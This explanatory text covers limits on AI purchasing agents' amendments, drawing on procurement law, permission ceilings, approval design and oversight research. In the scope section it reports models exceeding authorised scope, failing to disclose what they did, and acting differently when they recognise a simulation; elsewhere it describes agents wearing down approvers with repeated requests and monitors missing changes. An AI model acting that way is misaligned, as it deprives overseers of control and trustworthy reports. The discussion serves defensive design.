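When an order has several tolerances, its total can change by more than any one of them. Suppose the company allows 5% on both quantity and price. The agent may then order 21 laptops instead of 20 and pay €945 for each instead of €900. The total is €19,845, which is €1,845 or 10.25% more than the manager approved. If two values are multiplied together and have tolerances a and b, their product can rise by a + b + ab, which here is 5% + 5% + 0.25%.

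A limit on the total works better than a smaller tolerance on each value, because the agent can then use the whole 5% on either value. To keep the total within 5% using smaller tolerances, the company would have to allow about 2.5% on each value. For 20 laptops, that is half a laptop, so the quantity could not rise at all. The table adds a limit of €18,900 on the total, 5% above the approved amount, to the limits of 21 laptops and €945 per laptop.

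| Order | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 laptops at €945 | €18,900 | Passes |
| 21 laptops at €900 | €18,900 | Passes |
| 21 laptops at €945 | €19,845 | Fails on the total |
| 10 laptops at €1,800 | €18,000 | Fails on the price |
| 19 laptops at €945 | €17,955 | Passes |

The company still needs the separate limits, because with only a limit on the total, the agent could buy ten laptops at twice the price. The last row shows a milder form of this problem. The order costs €45 less than the approved one, but the company pays €855 more than it would for 19 laptops at the approved price. If the agent reported only the new total, this would look like a saving, so it should report each changed value. All three limits also have to be measured from the order the manager approved, because the agent may amend it more than once.

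## How permitted changes add up

If a company lets an agent accept price rises of up to 2% without a new review, the company also has to choose the price from which each rise is measured. Suppose the agent measures from the latest version of the order. The supplier raises the price of a laptop order from €18,000 to €18,360, and the agent accepts. When the supplier adds another 2%, the agent compares the new total with €18,360 and accepts again. After 20 such rises, the order costs about €26,750, which is 49% more than the manager approved. An auditor who checks the rises one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each was within the limit.

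### Why a tolerance drifts

An action stays within the original approval no matter how many times it is narrowed, but a series of small changes can add up to a large one. If each change may raise the total by up to 2%, an approved €18,000 can become €18,360 and then €18,727, which is about 4% above the original.

If each version may exceed the previous one by a tolerance t, n rises can take an approved value v₀ to v₀(1 + t)ⁿ. At 2%, the value doubles after about 35 rises. A tighter tolerance only delays this. At 0.5%, doubling takes about 139 rises, so an agent that updates its order every hour could double the value in six days.

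Twenty price changes are unlikely while a single order waits for a few days, but quite possible if the company buys laptops every month and the agent starts each order from the price of the last one. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since the supplier may be passing on its own costs and the agent is following its rule.

Small changes can also add up in details that aren't numerical. If a rule allows any "equivalent" model, the agent might replace the named laptop with one that has a slightly different screen, and later replace that one with a model with a smaller battery. After five substitutions, the laptop may have little in common with the one the manager chose, even though no single replacement looked important.

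### Ways to limit the total

A company can stop the drift by measuring every amendment from the approved order, by capping the total of all amendments, or by limiting how many amendments the agent may make. The table applies each rule to three sequences of changes. The cap is €360 and counts price falls as well as rises. The rule in the last column allows three amendments, each within 2% of the latest version.

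| Sequence | 2% from the latest version | 2% from the approved order | Cap of €360 | Three amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 price rises of 2% | All pass, ending at €26,747 | One passes, ending at €18,360 | One passes, ending at €18,360 | Three pass, ending at €19,102 |
| Price rises by 1.5% and returns to €900, five times over | All pass | All pass | Only the first rise passes | Three changes pass |
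| Four new delivery dates, all within the agreed deadline | All pass | All pass | All pass | Three pass |

Measuring from the approved order works best here because it stops the drift after one step and ignores price changes that cancel out. For a single value, a cap on the net total gives the same result, because successive changes add up to the difference between the first value and the last. If the price goes from €900 to €910, then to €905 and then to €915, the changes are +€10, −€5 and +€10, which add up to the €15 difference between €900 and €915.

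In the second row, the cap that counts falls blocks a return to the approved price, which is absurd. That cap makes sense only if each change has a cost of its own, such as a supplier's fee for reissuing the order. A net cap can allow too much, because unrelated changes can offset each other. For example, dropping two laptops and paying €100 more for each of the remaining 18 leaves the total at €18,000. A net cap, like any limit on the total, therefore also needs limits on the individual values.

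Limiting the number of amendments is crude because it blocks harmless changes of date and encourages the agent to save up changes and make them all at once. But a long run of changes can be a sign that the original plan no longer fits, which a cap on value may miss. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to count changes. In its model, repairing a plan usually takes less work than making a new one, but each repair leaves "patch debt", which makes later changes harder. Once the debt outweighs the work saved, the agent does better to start again. Operations researchers have studied a similar policy, in which the owner replaces a machine when it needs its kth repair.

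Tewari also calculates how many steps an agent has to recheck when one step of a plan breaks. If each of the n steps is equally likely to break, the average is 1 + R/n, where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. The average is 6.5 for 12 steps that each depend on the one before, and 2.5 for three separate chains of four steps. A change to a step in a long chain can therefore deserve more attention than the same change to a separate purchase. The paper is purely theoretical, by an author at an investment firm, and covers the work of revising plans rather than approvals, so a company would still have to choose its own limit.

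Whichever rule the company uses, the baseline should move only when an approver makes a new decision. If the manager reviews a price of €945 and accepts it, later changes can be measured from €945. But she can still approve the same drift if each request shows her only the latest change. Ten requests that each add 2% will raise the price by 22%, though no single request will look alarming. Each request should therefore also show the price she first approved.

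### Splitting an order and spreading the changes

An agent can reach the same result without amending anything. Suppose the company requires approval only for purchases of €10,000 or more. If the agent orders ten laptops for €9,000 on Monday and another ten on Tuesday, neither order needs approval, although a single order for €18,000 would. The agent may have a good reason to order separately, such as a supplier with only ten laptops in stock, but the manager still doesn't get to decide on the full purchase.

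To detect this, software has to keep a running total across orders. Kodathala and colleagues build one into their approval gateway, covering everything agents do on a user's behalf except reading. By default, the gateway requires a new approval when this activity exceeds five actions or $200 within 600 seconds, and no existing grant can replace that approval. In tests on the running gateway, the limit stopped payments that the researchers had split up. They also found that a budget under the payment standard AP2 limits total spending only if the company checking the mandates stores and adds up earlier payments.

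A rolling limit controls how fast an agent can spend, but not how much it spends in total. At the default of $200 every ten minutes, an agent could spend about $9,600 in an eight-hour day. The gateway's grants have their own maximum total, but the rolling limit also covers actions outside any grant, which may have no other limit. The default would not suit the laptop company, because a single laptop costs more than the limit and a ten-minute window would not add together orders placed on consecutive days. A limit of €10,000 per month might suit it better.

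The company also has to decide which orders to add together. A total for each supplier would miss a purchase that the agent divides between two suppliers. A total for each project could work unless the agent chooses the project label. It is safer to group orders by something the agent doesn't control, such as the budget that pays for them.

Changes can also build up across different details of one order. When two values are multiplied to give the total, changes within their tolerances can together raise the total by more than either tolerance allows. A limit in euros prevents this, but it does not restrict a later delivery date or a shorter warranty. One solution is to measure each change as a fraction of its tolerance and allow the amendment if the fractions add up to at most 1. This means that Σ|Δᵢ|/tᵢ ≤ 1, where Δᵢ is the change in detail i and tᵢ is its tolerance.

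For example, suppose the price may rise by 2% and delivery may slip by five days. A 1% rise uses 50% of the price allowance and a two-day delay uses 40% of the delay allowance. The total is 90%, so the order passes. Another day's delay brings the total to 110%, and the manager has to review the order. This method assumes that using half of one allowance matters as much as using half of another, which is only roughly true, but nobody has to decide how much money a day's delay is worth.

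### A legal model for changes to contracts

EU procurement law controls similar drift. Public bodies usually award large contracts through a competition. If the winner and the public body could then change the contract freely, the winner might get a deal that other firms couldn't bid for. Article 72 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) therefore requires a new procurement procedure, the equivalent of a fresh review, unless the change falls under one of the exceptions below. The structure of the law is useful here, although it doesn't cover a private company's laptop order.

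| Exception | Limit on value | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause in the original documents | None | The clause is clear, precise and unequivocal, and states what may change and when |
| Necessary additions by the same contractor | 50% of the original value for each change | Switching contractor is not possible for economic or technical reasons and would cause serious inconvenience or duplicate costs |
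| Unforeseeable circumstances | 50% of the original value for each change | A diligent public body could not have foreseen them |
| New contractor | None | A review clause allows it, the old contractor has been taken over or restructured, or the public body takes on its duties to subcontractors |
| Change that is not substantial | None | The change passes the test described below |
| Small change | Below 10% for goods and services or 15% for building works, counting all such changes together | The value is also below the thresholds at which the directive starts to apply |

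A review clause in a contract is like a free field. The parties agree in advance what may change, so the size of a change doesn't matter. But the clause cannot allow changes to the contract's overall nature.

A change is substantial if it makes the contract materially different in character. Article 72 also lists changes that count as substantial unless another exception covers them. These include new terms that could have attracted other bidders or led to a different winner, a shift in the economic balance towards the contractor that the contract did not provide for, and a considerable extension of the contract's scope. The article thus combines a fixed list with a counterfactual test of what other bidders might have done, which is easier to examine impartially than what one manager had in mind.

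Under the exception for small changes, public bodies don't have to apply most of this test. Suppose a public body has a €1 million contract for goods and adds goods worth €60,000, then later another €60,000. The second addition brings the total to €120,000, above the 10% limit, so it needs a different exception. If the public body had removed goods worth €30,000 in between, the net total would be €90,000 and the second addition could qualify as a small change.

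A net total would also allow the public body to remove €500,000 of one product and add €500,000 of another. The article guards against this with a separate rule that small changes may not alter the overall nature of the contract. A company that sets a net cap for its agents needs a similar rule, and a person may have to apply it.

The 50% limits are much looser because they apply to each change separately. Three additions of 50% could take a €1 million contract to €2.5 million, or to €3.375 million if each limit were based on the latest value instead of the original. In place of a cumulative cap, Article 72 provides that successive changes "shall not be aimed at circumventing this Directive". A court can examine documents and timing to work out what the parties intended. Software can't do this reliably before each amendment, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it made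 a change. A numerical cap on the total is the better model for agents, and auditors can look into motives afterwards.

Article 72 lets the baseline move only if the contract has an indexation clause, which adjusts the price according to an index. The adjusted price then becomes the reference for the 10%, 15% and 50% limits. The laptop company could similarly tie its baseline to a published exchange rate. It should not tie the baseline to the supplier's price list, because the supplier could then raise the limit whenever it liked.

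The right to amend also has to end at some point. De Bandt's *Clarifications from the CJEU about the notion "modification of contracts during their term"* describes a case in which a public body hired an electrical contractor for work on a school campus in Salzburg. A week after the contractor sent its final invoice, the public body gave it lighting work in another part of the campus without a competition. The public body argued that the new work modified the old contract, which it had not yet paid for. The EU's Court of Justice held that a contract can no longer be modified once the contractor has finished the work and sent its final invoice and the public body has accepted the work, even if payment is outstanding. Similarly, once the company has received and accepted the laptops, the agent should not be able to spend the rest of its tolerance on docking stations.

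On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the directive. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* gives the end of 2027 as the target for concluding negotiations. Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament had not yet appointed the member who will lead its work on the proposal. According to Mondaq's *The Commission's EU Public Procurement Act Proposal*, the proposal has clearer rules on contract modifications. Article 72 remains in force during the negotiations.

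### Amendments just below the limit

The sizes of past amendments can show whether someone is keeping them just under the limit. Price changes made for ordinary reasons should not cluster just below 2%. Suppose a company finds 10 price rises between 1.6% and 1.8%, 45 between 1.8% and 2%, and 4 between 2% and 2.2%. This pattern, which economists call bunching, suggests that a supplier or an agent is choosing amounts that avoid a review. The company can look for the same pattern in order values just below the approval threshold.

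Bunching doesn't prove that the company has lost money, since a supplier that planned a 2.3% rise but settled for 2% has saved it some. The comparison also needs a record of every amendment, including those that passed automatically and those that the agent withdrew when it learned they would need a review. Public records under Article 72 are probably missing some amendments. The article requires public bodies to publish a notice when they rely on either of the exceptions with a 50% limit, but not for changes under the 10% and 15% limits, where an outsider would want to look for bunching.

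### A ceiling for agents whose permissions grow

An agent's limits can drift, just as its orders can. Companies often give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. The laptop company might raise the price tolerance from 2% to 4% after 50 orders without a complaint, and later to 6%. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies how to allow such increases while keeping their total under control.

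In this design, the user fixes a ceiling B, the set of all effects the agent may have under one grant of authority. The agent's current permissions at time t are Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B, where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set of permissions the system proposes for it. Any part of the proposal outside B has no effect. The agent can give up permissions freely, but it needs evidence, such as a record of successful work, to gain them. However strong the evidence, only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling.

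The theorem holds because the checking software identifies every effect of an action, the agent's current permissions cover every effect the software identifies, and those permissions stay within the ceiling B. So no effect falls outside B, however often the permissions change. This assumes that the software checks every relevant action, never misses an effect and is beyond the agent's control, and that any helper agents stay within a ceiling the user has set.

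Zhang and Zhang also work out what happens if good performance can raise the ceiling. If the agent can produce the necessary evidence on its own, the only guaranteed limit is the highest ceiling it can eventually reach. A company that plans to move from 2% to 20% in stages, based on the agent's own record, accepts a worst case of 20% from the first day.

Permissions also tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because nothing makes the agent give them up. The paper suggests removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the company's usual exposure but not the worst case, since the agent can earn the permission back the same way.

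The theorem limits which effects the agent may have, but not how often they occur. If the ceiling allows an order of up to €18,900, each of 20 such orders is within it. The design therefore adds a usage budget, a maximum number of actions under each grant. Combinations of actions are harder to control. Zhang and Zhang note that a tool for reading files and a tool for sending data may each seem low-risk, but an agent with both can send out a confidential file. Their work is entirely formal and includes no measurements of how often these problems occur.

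### Showing approvers the combined effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people who approve one step at a time notice when permitted steps together break a rule. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the report.

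The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them equally among four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
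| The exact values, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of combining those facts into one statement. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so the statement may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

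Real approvers may do worse, because they rarely see an unsafe request and have less reason to be alert. The study also didn't test price changes or other amendments. Those may be easier to present, since a single line can show the manager that the price has risen from €900 to €954 over three changes. Her time still matters, though, and people in the study took about twice as long with the fullest screens as with the short description.

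Software has to remember earlier steps to produce the combined statement. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files the agent reads and writes, and traces each new file back to its sources. It detected 86.2% of the test cases in which the violation depended on earlier steps, and 20.0% without its memory of what had accumulated.

In tests with two small language models, the monitor also blocked actions automatically. Without it, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs designed to provoke them. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. The monitor also stopped some legitimate work. Out of 120 harmless runs for each model, one agent completed 100 instead of 104, and the other completed 106 instead of 110.

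### When the limit stops honest work

A drawback of cumulative limits is that they tend to stop the agent near the end of a long task. Suppose an agent is equipping new staff over three months, and its amendments may add no more than €360 in total. Early price rises use up €350. The day before the last person starts work, the delivery fee goes up by €12, and the agent has to stop and ask. Nobody would object to the €12, and if that rise had come first, the agent would have paid it without asking. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge the general problem that a low ceiling interrupts useful work.

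The order in which the changes arrive determines which one triggers the review. But the manager then decides on the whole €362, a total she has never considered, and not just the €12 that triggered the review. The cap also requires only one review from her in three months, far fewer than exact matching would. The agent can reduce the disruption by asking earlier, for example when it has used three-quarters of the cap and can still wait weeks for an answer.

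The company can also set a cap that suits the length of the task. Honest changes in both directions partly cancel out. If each of n changes is about the same size s and equally likely to be up or down, the net total is typically around s√n. Twenty such changes of 1% would typically move the price by about 4.5%, while 20 rises of 1% of the original price would add 20%. A net cap of 9%, twice the typical movement, would allow nearly all honest variation and stop a steady climb before it reached 10%. Real prices often have a trend, so the company would have to allow for general inflation separately, as an indexation clause does.

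These adjustments won't help if the manager grants another €360 every time the agent runs out. The cap would then work like the 2% tolerance measured from the latest version, except that the manager would approve each step. Every request for more must show the total since the first approval, so she sees €362 the first time and about €720 the next.

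## Who decides whether a change is within bounds

A limit such as "up to €918 per laptop" could be applied by the agent proposing the change, a second language model, a fixed program or a person. Any of them can check that €915 is below €918. It is harder to judge whether a newer laptop is a fair substitute, and they may disagree.

| Judge | What it can assess | How it errs | Who can influence it |
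|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The whole task and the reason for the change | Allows changes that help it finish | Its developer, and anyone whose text it reads |
| A second model | Whether the change fits the request | Accepts plausible substitutes and refuses harmless oddities | Whoever supplies the text it reads |
| A fixed program | Anything written down as a value or condition | Misses what nobody wrote down and accepts false inputs | Whoever writes the rule or supplies the inputs |
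| A person | Unrecorded reasons, and facts that take a phone call | Approves without reading | The agent, through its wording and its number of requests |

### The agent as its own judge

The agent often knows the most about a change, because it has read the task, the catalogue and the error message that made the change necessary. But developers train agents to complete tasks, and allowing the change is often the quickest way to complete one.

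This conflict is common in software maintenance, where an agent may start fixing one file and find that the fix requires changing another. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave a coding agent a boundary contract for each task. The contract sorts files into four roles. The agent may change editable files, may only read inspect-only files, and must leave protected files alone. Required files are those the task should involve, such as a test that the request never mentions. Before the coding agent began, a separate agent wrote each contract from prepared notes on the software.

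The researchers ran 40 tasks on one company's system of more than 2,900 files, once with a contract and once without.

| Result over 40 tasks | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Fully acceptable results | 9 | 18 |

Some of the improvement probably came from the contract pointing to the right files. But in the 21 tasks where the agent changed at least one of the same files both times, unneeded edits fell from 29 to 9, so the contract also seems to have made the agent more selective after it had found the right place. This was a small pilot with one agent, and the reviewers judged the results without running the system's full set of tests.

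The contracts were only advisory, and some tasks failed because the contract was too narrow. Eun and colleagues describe three ways to handle an agent that needs a file outside its scope. The company can forbid the change, the agent can ask a person or another agent to extend the scope, or the agent can extend the scope itself and record why. The pilot did not compare them. The third option lets the agent override the contract whenever it disagrees with it. Asking for an extension takes little effort in this case, since the request only needs to name the file and the reason.

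### Reported problems with scope

OpenAI tested whether its models keep to their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped its planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model pushed ahead with tasks without requesting permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.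 One model can't establish a general pattern, but the persistence that helps a model find another way to finish a task is dangerous when that way needs permission.

OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the model's documents follow users' directions more closely, but gives no results on scope.

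Good results on one test may not carry over to another. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. With its standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, justifying this as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

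An agent could give the same two reasons for replacing the manager's laptop with a newer one. The second reason also reverses the rule for advance limits, under which any detail nobody mentioned has to stay as it was. If the agent flags a change as doubtful, the company should still send the order to review, but the agent's opinion that a change is minor should not exempt the order from any check.

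### What a second model needs to see

Some companies already use a second language model to approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in this role, using 23 altered or unwanted actions and 11 harmless ones. The models judged each action from the agent's own description and from a card that trusted software produced from the real call.

| What the model saw | Altered or unwanted actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
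|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card showing the real call | 98% | 16% |

Each model refused between 13% and 52% of the unwanted actions when judging from the description, and between 90% and 100% when judging from the card. The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from better information. Some descriptions contained no sign of the problem, so even a perfect judge could not have found it from them.

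The 16% overstates how often the card would lead models to refuse harmless actions in ordinary use. Of the 103 refusals of harmless actions, 88 cited placeholder text on the card in place of a real message. Without those 88, the rate would be 2%. The placeholders could also have raised the rate at which models refused unwanted actions, but with the card that rate is still 92% if we count every such refusal that mentioned a placeholder as a miss.

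The models were weakest on visible substitutions. They refused 88% of these, and some models accepted a changed value because it looked plausible, as a newer laptop at the same price would. The experiment tested whether an action fitted the user's task, not whether a small departure from an approved order was acceptable. It is good evidence that models notice differences when they see the real call, but much weaker evidence that they can judge which differences matter.

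When the researchers removed the agent's explanation from the card, none of these models changed more than 2 of its 34 decisions. In a separate test with a simulated approver that always believed the agent, however, unwanted actions succeeded 54% of the time with the explanation on the card and 5% without it. A company that doesn't know which kind of approver it has should leave the explanation off.

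Suppose 10 of every 1,000 amendments are bad and the model refuses 98% of those. If it also refuses 2% of the harmless ones, the manager receives about 30 orders to review, 20 of them harmless. If it refuses 16% of the harmless ones, she receives about 168, 158 of them harmless. Both are far fewer than the full 1,000. All the model calls in the experiment cost $8.48, or roughly a tenth of a cent per decision.

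The harm a mistake can do depends on what the company lets the model do. If the model can only send orders to the manager, a mistake wastes some of her time or leaves the other checks to catch the problem. If it can also clear a new bank account, one mistake could cost €18,000. A supplier may also be able to influence the model, because the card can include text the supplier wrote, such as a product description calling the newer laptop an "approved replacement".

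### Fixed programs and false inputs

A program gives the same answer every time, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) uses this property in a design for large companies. One part of the system proposes an action, a second decides by fixed rules whether to allow it, and a third issues the permission. The paper is a conceptual preprint by an IBM architect, with no peer review or measurements.

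Goujon points out that if an agent falsifies the facts it passes to such a program, the program will reliably reach a false verdict. Suppose the company allows any laptop that its repair contract covers. If the agent only has to set a field called "covered" to "yes", the program relies on the agent's claim. Goujon's remedy is for the program to collect the decisive facts itself or get them from a component other than the agent under review. For the laptop, the program would look up the model number in the repair provider's list. The company must also choose that list in advance, because agents are unreliable at naming sources, as shown by the coding agents that left out files behind a deployment.

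A program can compare memory and screen size, but it has no list to check for whether the new staff will find the laptop too heavy to carry between offices. It should send such questions to someone who can answer them, and not pass the change just because no condition failed.

### What a person adds

Only the manager both knows why she chose the laptop and can phone the supplier about a new bank account. But approval fatigue can lead her to approve changes without using that knowledge or making the call, particularly if the agent controls how often it asks. Kodathala and colleagues found that repeated requests always got an unwanted action past a simulated approver when the system had no limits on requests, and 45% to 60% of the time with limits.

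Their gateway merges identical requests, shows one request at a time in each session, and locks out a requester after three refusals. An amendment rule needs a similar limit that also covers near-identical requests. If the manager refuses a price of €945, the agent should not be able to return with €944, then €943, until she gives in or misreads one. The software can count all refusals under the same approval toward the limit, whatever the price.

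### When the approver edits the order

A person reviewing an order can also change it. If the manager cuts the laptop order to 19 on the approval screen, her edit is a new approval, because she has seen the altered order and decided it may run. No tolerance applies to her edits, so she could halve the quantity or choose another supplier. The software should give the edited order a new digest and a new risk score, as it would any new request. It should also keep the agent's version so an auditor can see who changed what.

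She has to approve the finished order, though, and one edit can change other details. If the supplier gives a discount only on 20 or more, cutting the order to 19 may raise the price to €930. The software should therefore recalculate the order and show it to her again before accepting her decision. Under a related rule, Kodathala and colleagues' approval page never rebuilds a card already on the screen, so the details can't change while somebody is reading them.

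An edit counts as an approval only if the editor has the authority to approve the edited order. Suppose the manager can spend up to €20,000. If she raises the quantity to 22 at €915 each, the order costs €20,130, and somebody with a higher limit has to approve it. The company may also let an assistant correct the delivery address but not approve the order. If two people have to approve a purchase and the second edits it, the first has approved a different order and needs to see the new version. In each case, the software must check the editor's authority against the edited order, not the original.

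The agent may also replan after the edit. It still has the task of equipping 20 people, so it may order one laptop from another supplier. The manager approved only the order for 19, and ordering another is a new action. She might have cut the quantity because one of the 20 is no longer joining.

An approver's comment needs different treatment from an edit. If she types "find something cheaper", the agent has to choose a laptop she hasn't seen, so the new order needs her approval unless she set a limit that a program can check, such as "any model on the repair list for up to €850".

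An editing feature also needs a way to replace the stored order before it runs, and the company has to control who can make that replacement. In some of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues examined, an add-on, the stored history or the software that resumed the paused run could change the action after approval. The system should accept replacement values only if they arrive with the approver's own decision on them. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the approver's phone would have to produce a new signature covering the edited order.

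### Adjusting first and reporting afterwards

The company could instead let the agent make the change and tell the manager afterward. The agent would order the laptops at €915 without delay, and she could cancel the order if she objected. This works only if the agent's report mentions the change, she reads it in time, and the company can still undo the purchase.

The misreporting by GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt the first condition. A second model could look for anything the agent left out, but research on such monitors is also discouraging. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on records of software work. One set of records came from 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models read each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should check.

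The models' average scores for matching the right decision ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Organising the records into linked groups of evidence helped most of the models, but the best average was still only 0.52. Long records made the work harder. On average, three of the models found at least one key piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third.

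Another test used 500 software changes that the software's existing tests didn't detect, although each change made the software behave differently from its documentation. Without the organised evidence, the models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for understanding what had changed. Two language models scored both tests, so the exact values are uncertain, but they suggest that models could miss many changes.

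Sun and colleagues also gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a review step, which includes judging whether a change to the plan needs another check, disclosure to the user or the user's approval. In five cases adapted from real research problems, Codex disclosed the main issue only when it had the review step. In one, a backup procedure had changed how an experiment generated random numbers, and Codex told the user and restored the original method. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the system, so the results don't show how often it would work.

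A report on a purchase order is much easier to produce. A program can compare the approved order with the one the agent placed and list every changed value, so the report doesn't have to rely on the agent's account or on a monitor. The comparison would show the price of €915 and the new model number, but not that the new model doesn't fit the company's docking stations. The monitors in the study often missed this kind of consequence.

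The time available to undo a change includes the time it takes someone to notice it. If the supplier accepts free cancellations for 24 hours and the agent places the order on Friday evening, a report that the manager reads on Monday comes too late to serve as a check. Goujon proposes that companies should be able to undo any autonomous action within five minutes, and requires a person to approve irreversible actions beforehand. The five-minute limit is an untested design target, and it doesn't include the time it takes to notice the change.

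Reporting afterwards therefore suits a small price rise on an order that the company can cancel. It doesn't suit the new bank account, because the company may be unable to recover €18,000 from a stranger, or a confidential email, because the company can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it. Reports also take time to read. Goujon's illustrative budget assumes that supervising autonomous actions uses up 20% of the labour cost they save. If the manager doesn't respond to a report, she may never have opened it, so the company should not record her silence as approval or use the new price as the baseline for later changes.

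### Who can change the rule

Anyone who can raise the price tolerance from 2% to 20% has no need to influence the judge. Goujon deals with this by making it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one:

1. A policy engineer drafts any change that would permit more, such as a higher spending limit or a new kind of action.
2. Two other people must sign it before it takes effect. One sets the objectives and limits for the agents, and the other audits the rules.
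3. Either of those two can tighten a rule immediately and notify the others afterwards. They can do this only in ways the signed rule already provides for, such as lowering an existing limit.
4. The tightened rule then goes through the ordinary process of drafting and two signatures.

No one can both draft and audit the same rules, and agents have no write access to the stored rules. This protects the company against one careless or dishonest person, but not against two people who sign without reading. Goujon also acknowledges that a program can't tell a harmful rule from a legitimate one if the right people have signed it.

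It makes sense to treat loosening a rule differently from tightening it because mistakes usually have different consequences. Wrongly loosening the price tolerance may lose the company money before anybody notices, while wrongly tightening it sends the manager more requests. Goujon argues that a refusal creates no new security risk, but it can do other damage when work is already under way. A lower limit on database changes could stop a migration halfway and leave the company's records unusable. The person tightening the rule should therefore also decide whether linked steps that have already begun may finish.

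A change can tighten a rule for some orders and loosen it for others. If the company replaces "2% or €360, whichever is lower" with a flat limit of €300, the limit falls from €360 to €300 for the €18,000 laptop order but rises from €100 to €300 for a €5,000 order. A change should take the quick route only if the new rule permits nothing that the old one didn't, which is the inclusion test applied to the rule itself. Reversing an earlier tightening also permits more, so it should need two signatures even though the company has used the old limit before.

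If the rule changes while an approved order is waiting, an amendment to that order should, in general, have to satisfy both the rule in force at approval and the rule in force when the action runs. If the manager approved the laptops under a 2% tolerance and the company then raises it to 4%, the agent should still have only 2%, because that was the rule when she decided. If the company instead lowers it to 1%, the agent should have 1%.

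Replacing the model that reviews amendments can loosen the company's rule without changing its text. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, models with the same instructions and the same cards refused between 90% and 100% of the unwanted actions and between 0% and 39% of the harmless ones. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems also show that a newer version can be worse at respecting limits. If a model can approve amendments, the company should therefore test any replacement on past orders and then require the same two signatures as for raising a limit.

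## Unforeseen changes when the approver cannot be reached

Suppose the supplier cancels the laptop order at midnight. Another supplier has 20 of the same model at €900 each, but its offer expires in an hour and the manager isn't answering her phone. The company's rule requires a new review for any change of supplier. The agent can follow the rule and lose the offer, or buy the laptops and report the purchase in the morning. Many managers would thank a human assistant for buying them, and the law on human agents gives some support to that decision.

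### What a human agent may assume

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, lets the agent do more than the principal has spelled out. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains that the agent also has implied authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even though nobody mentioned it.

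Applied to the laptops, the argument for buying has four steps:

1. The manager wanted 20 new staff to have laptops by 12 June.
2. The original supplier will no longer provide them.
3. The new offer provides the same laptops at the same price.
4. A reasonable person in the agent's position would conclude that she cared more about the laptops than about the supplier, so buying them is within the agent's authority.

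The last step is the weak one, because section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires the agent to interpret the principal's wishes in light of everything it knows, and this agent knows that a new supplier needs a review. It can't reasonably conclude that the manager wants it to skip a review the company has told it to request. Section 8.09 also requires the agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The cancellation may therefore leave the agent with less authority than before, for example if the manager chose the original supplier because it also repairs the laptops.

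A replacement offer also comes with its own terms. In one of Open Casebook's examples, a man hires someone to buy first-edition gaming books. The buyer may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that requires arbitration of the man's unrelated legal claims. The midnight offer might similarly prohibit returns, a condition the manager never considered.

### When the law allows more in an emergency

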